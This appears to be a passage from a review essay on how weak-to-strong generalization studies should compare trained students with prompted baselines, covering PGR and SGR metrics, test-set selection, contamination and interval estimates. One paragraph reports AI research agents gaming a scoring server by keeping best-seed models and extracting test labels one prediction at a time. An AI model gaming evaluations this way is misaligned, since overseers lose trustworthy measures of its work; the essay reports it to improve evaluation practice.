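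Suppose a student trained on weak labels scored 70% on one of these tasks while the prompted base model scored 50%. The student would beat prompting by 20 points, but the strong model might have gained as much or more from training on its own labels. That self-trained model is also a version of the strong model with no weak supervision, so whether a student meets Somerstep's criterion depends on how much effort researchers put into the unsupervised version.

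One of the tasks used people as the weak supervisors. Given two blog posts, the model had to judge which was more likely to have been written by a man. Five annotators labelled 48 training pairs, and only 53.8% of their labels were correct. They scored 60% on a sample of test pairs. The model trained on its own labels reached 79.7%, close to the 80.5% it reached with correct labels. It did much worse when prompted with the human labels.

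The method fails when the model can't infer what people want. The researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and prompted Llama 70B only to judge which of two poems was better. The labels the model chose itself were no more accurate than chance. Weak supervision can supply this kind of information, but so can a one-sentence instruction. That instruction would be the right baseline here, as in the pirate task.

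These tasks are all classification, but the team also trained an assistant that writes answers. A base version of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet labelled 5,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers trained a reward model on those labels and used it for reinforcement learning. The resulting assistant scored about as well on average as one trained the same way on Anthropic's production human labels, doing better at chat and safety but worse at mathematics and code. The test compares two trained assistants, so it does not show how much either improved on a prompted Sonnet.

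### Chosen prompts and leaked questions

A prompted baseline can also be too high. If researchers try several prompts and report the best test score, they have chosen the prompt using correct answers that the student never had. Suppose ten prompts each have a true accuracy of 56% on the 1,319 GSM8K test questions. Each measured score has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the highest of ten independent scores would be about 2 points too high on average. In practice the inflation would be smaller because the prompts are tested on the same questions. If some prompts really are better, choosing by test score raises the baseline further.

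Researchers can favour the student in the same way by choosing the training settings with the best test scores. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they checked students against correct answers many times while developing their methods, although they set aside GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks for later tests.

Anthropic's experiment with AI agents as researchers was a more extreme case. The agents could submit predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that some agents trained with many random seeds, kept the model with the best score and used it to train the next one. Others worked out test labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the PGR. The team recommends testing such methods on new datasets. Selection can inflate the score of a prompt or a student, so the remedy is to apply the same rules to both.

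Leaked test questions are harder to deal with. Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that the GPT-4 models had read questions similar to those in SciQ, one of their science datasets. They conjecture that this exposure raises prompted scores more than fine-tuned ones, which would make training look worse than it is. They propose this as something to test and offer no direct evidence for it.

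### Supervision gap recovered

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, built the strong model's own starting score into their measure. They studied a related problem in which people can label easy questions correctly but can't label hard ones. Their measure, the supervision gap recovered (SGR), is

SGR = (E − U) / (H − U).

All three scores are for the same strong model on hard test questions. E is its score after learning from easy examples, H is its score after learning from hard ones, and U is its zero-shot score. An SGR of 100% means easy examples worked as well as hard ones, and 0% means they were no better than a zero-shot prompt. The formula has the same form as recovery from the prompted baseline, with zero-shot as the prompt.

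Hase and colleagues preferred the unsupervised strong model to the weak floor as a lower reference because, in their experiments, it did far better than a supervised weaker model. In that situation, a student can beat a weak supervisor without learning anything useful.

The main tests used Llama-2-70b on school science, high-school and university science and mathematics, general knowledge and GSM8K. For GSM8K, easy problems took two or three steps and hard ones six to eleven. SGR, the share of the gap recovered, was usually between 70% and 100%, but it fell when the examples were much easier than the test questions. On university questions, the model recovered 74% of the gap with examples from an eighth-grade science test and 57% with third-grade examples.

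Only some of these figures are evidence about training. Hase and colleagues count few-shot prompting as "finetuning", and most of their main results come from prompts with eight or ten examples. In those results, the E in the formula is a prompted baseline with trusted examples, and SGR measures how far it improves on zero-shot. They also trained a compressed copy of the model with LoRA on 160 examples. SGR stayed in the same range on three of the four datasets, but easy examples did less well on GSM8K.

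A zero-shot lower reference also works badly when a base model responds poorly without examples. The table shows the same student, Llama2-70b after naive fine-tuning on Gemma-2b's GSM8K solutions, measured from three lower references. Its score is 29.04 and its ceiling is 71.95 in each case.

| Lower reference | Reference score | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompt with Gemma-2b's solutions | 56.48 | −177% |
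| Weak floor | 25.17 | +8% |
| Zero-shot prompt, step by step | 18.35 | +20% |

In this case, using the strong model's zero-shot score as the baseline instead of the weak model's score makes the student look better. Measured from that zero-shot score, the few-shot prompt alone recovers 71% of the gap. A measure that starts from the untrained model's score is therefore only as informative as the prompt used to get that score.

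Hase and colleagues could not rule out that questions from their four datasets, including GSM8K, were in Llama-2-70b's training data. Yang and colleagues also used Llama-2-70b and GSM8K in their experiments. If the model had memorised some answers, part of its few-shot score would be recall, and part of the drop in its score after weak training could be lost recall. Hase and colleagues suggest using private tests, or tests written after the training data were collected.

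### Baselines in studies of written answers

Many studies of weak supervision report only the weak floor and the strong ceiling. In *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, Ye, Xiao and Hui (2025) set out to test tasks closer to practical alignment work than the usual yes-or-no questions. Two of their three tasks still ask the model to choose between two labels. In one, it decides whether a request is unsafe, and in the other, whether an excerpt from a privacy policy is relevant to a question.

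In the toxicity task, the model continues a sentence, and an automatic service rates the continuation's toxicity. The models were GPT-1 and GPT-2, apparently with GPT-1 as the supervisor. The average toxicity was 0.259 for the supervisor, 0.222 for the student and 0.200 for the ceiling model. The student's text was less toxic than its supervisor's, but the paper gives no toxicity score for the student before training, so we can't tell whether training on the weak model's text made it better or worse.

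Ye and colleagues give the student's PGR as 0.373, but their own formula gives

(0.222 − 0.259) / (0.200 − 0.259) ≈ 0.63.

The printed figure mistakenly gives the share of the gap that remains. This error is easy to make when lower scores are better, and reporting the result in the original units avoids it.

PGR can also fall when a better supervisor improves the student, as happened on their safety task. When the team trained several weak supervisors and combined their labels by vote, the student's accuracy rose from 75.0% to 75.4%. PGR fell from 18.1% to 17.4%, because voting also raised its floor, the accuracy of the weak labels, from 72.5% to 73.1%. Comparing the student with the untrained strong model avoids this problem, because that model's score doesn't depend on the supervisor.

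*Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) applies weak supervision to agents, which are models that complete a task through a series of actions. Llama3-8B was trained on a weaker model's records of its attempts, including the failed ones. It consistently beat the fine-tuned weak model, by up to 4.3% with preference training. On simulated science experiments, a version that combined the best parts of many attempts outperformed one of the ceiling models trained on expert records. These comparisons show that failed attempts can be useful, but they don't show how well Llama3-8B would have done with a few of the weak model's records in its prompt.

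The next table compares these two studies with others that have written outputs. The reference scores come from each study's main comparisons. For a chat model, "starting score" means its score before training on the weaker model's outputs. The last column gives the sign of the gain over prompting.

| Study | Task | Student | Supervisor | Reference scores | Gain over prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
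| Yang and colleagues, 2024 | Mathematics | Llama2-70b | Llama2-7b, Gemma-2b, Mistral-7b | Floor, ceiling, few-shot with weak examples | Negative for five of six pairs |
| Somerstep and colleagues, 2024 | Pirate persona | GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini | Four small models | Starting score | Negative for content |
| Yuan and colleagues, 2025 | Mathematics | Qwen2.5 base models | Smaller Qwen2.5 models after reinforcement learning | Floor, ceiling, zero-shot | Positive for three of four pairs on MATH |
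| Shi and colleagues, 2025 | Mathematics | Llama 3 70B, DeepSeek 67B | Smaller chat models | Floor, ceiling | Unknown |
| Ye and colleagues, 2025 | Sentence continuations | GPT-2 | GPT-1 | Floor, ceiling | Unknown |
| *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories*, 2025 | Agent tasks | Llama3-8B | A weaker fine-tuned model | Floor, ceilings | Unknown |
| Geng and colleagues, 2025 | Chat answers | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Several weaker models | Starting score | Negative for imitation, slightly positive for preference tuning |
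| *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization*, 2025 | Instruction following | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama3-8B-Instruct | 3B models of the same families | Starting score | Positive for the paper's method, negative for some others |
| *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, 2026 | Question answering | Qwen3-8B, Tülu3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Starting score | Negative for imitation |

Six of the nine studies report a score for the untrained strong model, and in all six, training on weak outputs left the model below that score in at least one case. In the main comparisons of the other three, the trained strong model scored higher than its weak supervisor, but those comparisons don't show whether it also beat prompting. The nine studies aren't a random sample, so the table can't show how common the loss is.

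All four studies with chat models as students report a starting score, probably because a chat model gives usable answers from the outset. With a base model, researchers have to decide how to prompt it before measuring its starting score.

Anthropic's 2026 summary of its experiment with AI researchers explains PGR without mentioning a prompted baseline. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train Qwen3-4B-Base with labels from Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat. Human researchers had reached a PGR of 0.23 on chat preferences after a week of tuning earlier methods, and the Claude copies reached 0.97. Their best method also reached a PGR of 0.94 in judging mathematics and 0.47 in judging code. In a trial with Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production systems, one of the leading methods produced no statistically significant improvement.

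The technical account by Wen, Qiu and colleagues plots zero-shot prompting on the same PGR scale as four training methods. This comparison is especially useful because some of the agents' methods rely on the strong model's own prompted judgements, so a high PGR partly reflects what the model could already do from a prompt. One method, with a PGR of 0.78, prompts the untrained model for its preference in several ways, estimates when the weak labels are reliable, and combines those labels with the model's preferences. Another relied heavily on zero-shot predictions and worked on mathematics but failed on code, where those predictions were much worse.

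### A fair comparison

A repeat of the Llama2-70b experiment could deal with most of these problems. Researchers would test the untrained model with no examples, with examples written by the weak supervisor, and with trusted examples. They would then give the trained student the same prompts, as in the recovery test.

Studies could also add a prompt with very easy examples in the right format. Hase and colleagues did this on two datasets and found that accuracy still depended on how difficult the examples were, so learning the format did not explain the whole benefit. On GSM8K, prompting with sums such as 2 + 3, each with a line of working, would measure how much of the gain from zero-shot to few-shot came from the format.

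Researchers should use the same program to extract final answers from the student and the untrained model, and check by hand a sample of the answers it marks wrong for each. If the student scores 29% and 10 of 100 sampled "wrong" answers are actually right, its true accuracy is about 36%. For multiple-choice questions, researchers can avoid extracting answers by comparing the probabilities the model gives to each option, as Hase and colleagues did.

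**Choice of prompts.** Researchers could write five prompts in advance, each with a different random set of examples, and report the average score and the range. If they want to select one, they need a method that doesn't use test answers. They could sample ten answers to each training question and choose the prompt whose answers agree most often, although a model can also repeat a wrong answer consistently. The weak supervisor's labels would be a poor guide because they would favour prompts that lead the strong model to repeat the supervisor's mistakes. Researchers should also choose the student's learning rate and number of epochs without using test answers.

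The student and the baseline should have the same number of attempts, length limit and degree of randomness. If the student's answer is the most common of ten, the baseline's should be too. Voting can raise a score a great deal when wrong answers are scattered, so a student with ten attempts could beat a baseline with one without being any better. A long few-shot prompt adds computation to every query, which researchers can report separately.

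When a method adds a training step that would help any model, the reference models should get that step too. Burns and colleagues did this for reward modelling. They first trained the student to predict the text of chatbot conversations, without the human preferences, which improved its later results with weak labels. They gave the ceiling model the same extra training, and PGR still rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points.

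**Intervals.** Because both models answer the same questions, researchers should count the questions on which they differ. Let b be the number that only the student gets right, c the number that only the prompted model gets right, and N the number of questions. The gain over prompting is (b − c)/N, and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N.

On the 500 MATH problems, the student supervised by Gemma-2b answered 50 correctly and the few-shot baseline answered 63, a loss of 2.6 points. The standard error of that loss depends on b, the number of problems only the student answered correctly, and c, the number only the baseline answered correctly. If b is 10 and c is 23, the standard error is 1.1 points, and the loss is 2.3 times as large. If b is 40 and c is 53, the standard error is 1.9 points, and the loss could easily be due to chance. The published accuracies are the same in both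 cases, so a study should report b and c or release the individual answers.

Researchers also need several seeds to capture variation between training runs. Hase and colleagues used five, each with a different selection of training data. They calculated confidence intervals by bootstrapping, or resampling the results many times with replacement and recording how much the estimate varies.

An average score may not show where the student fails. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) examines four ways of training on safety data, including supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It finds that variance in the strong model can give early warning that the model is becoming confidently wrong on examples in the supervisor's blind spots. Researchers could check for such failures by calculating the gain over prompting separately for questions the weak supervisor got right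 and those it got wrong. A loss concentrated in the second group would suggest that the student had copied its supervisor's mistakes, while a similar loss in both groups would point to a more general change, such as shorter or less careful working.
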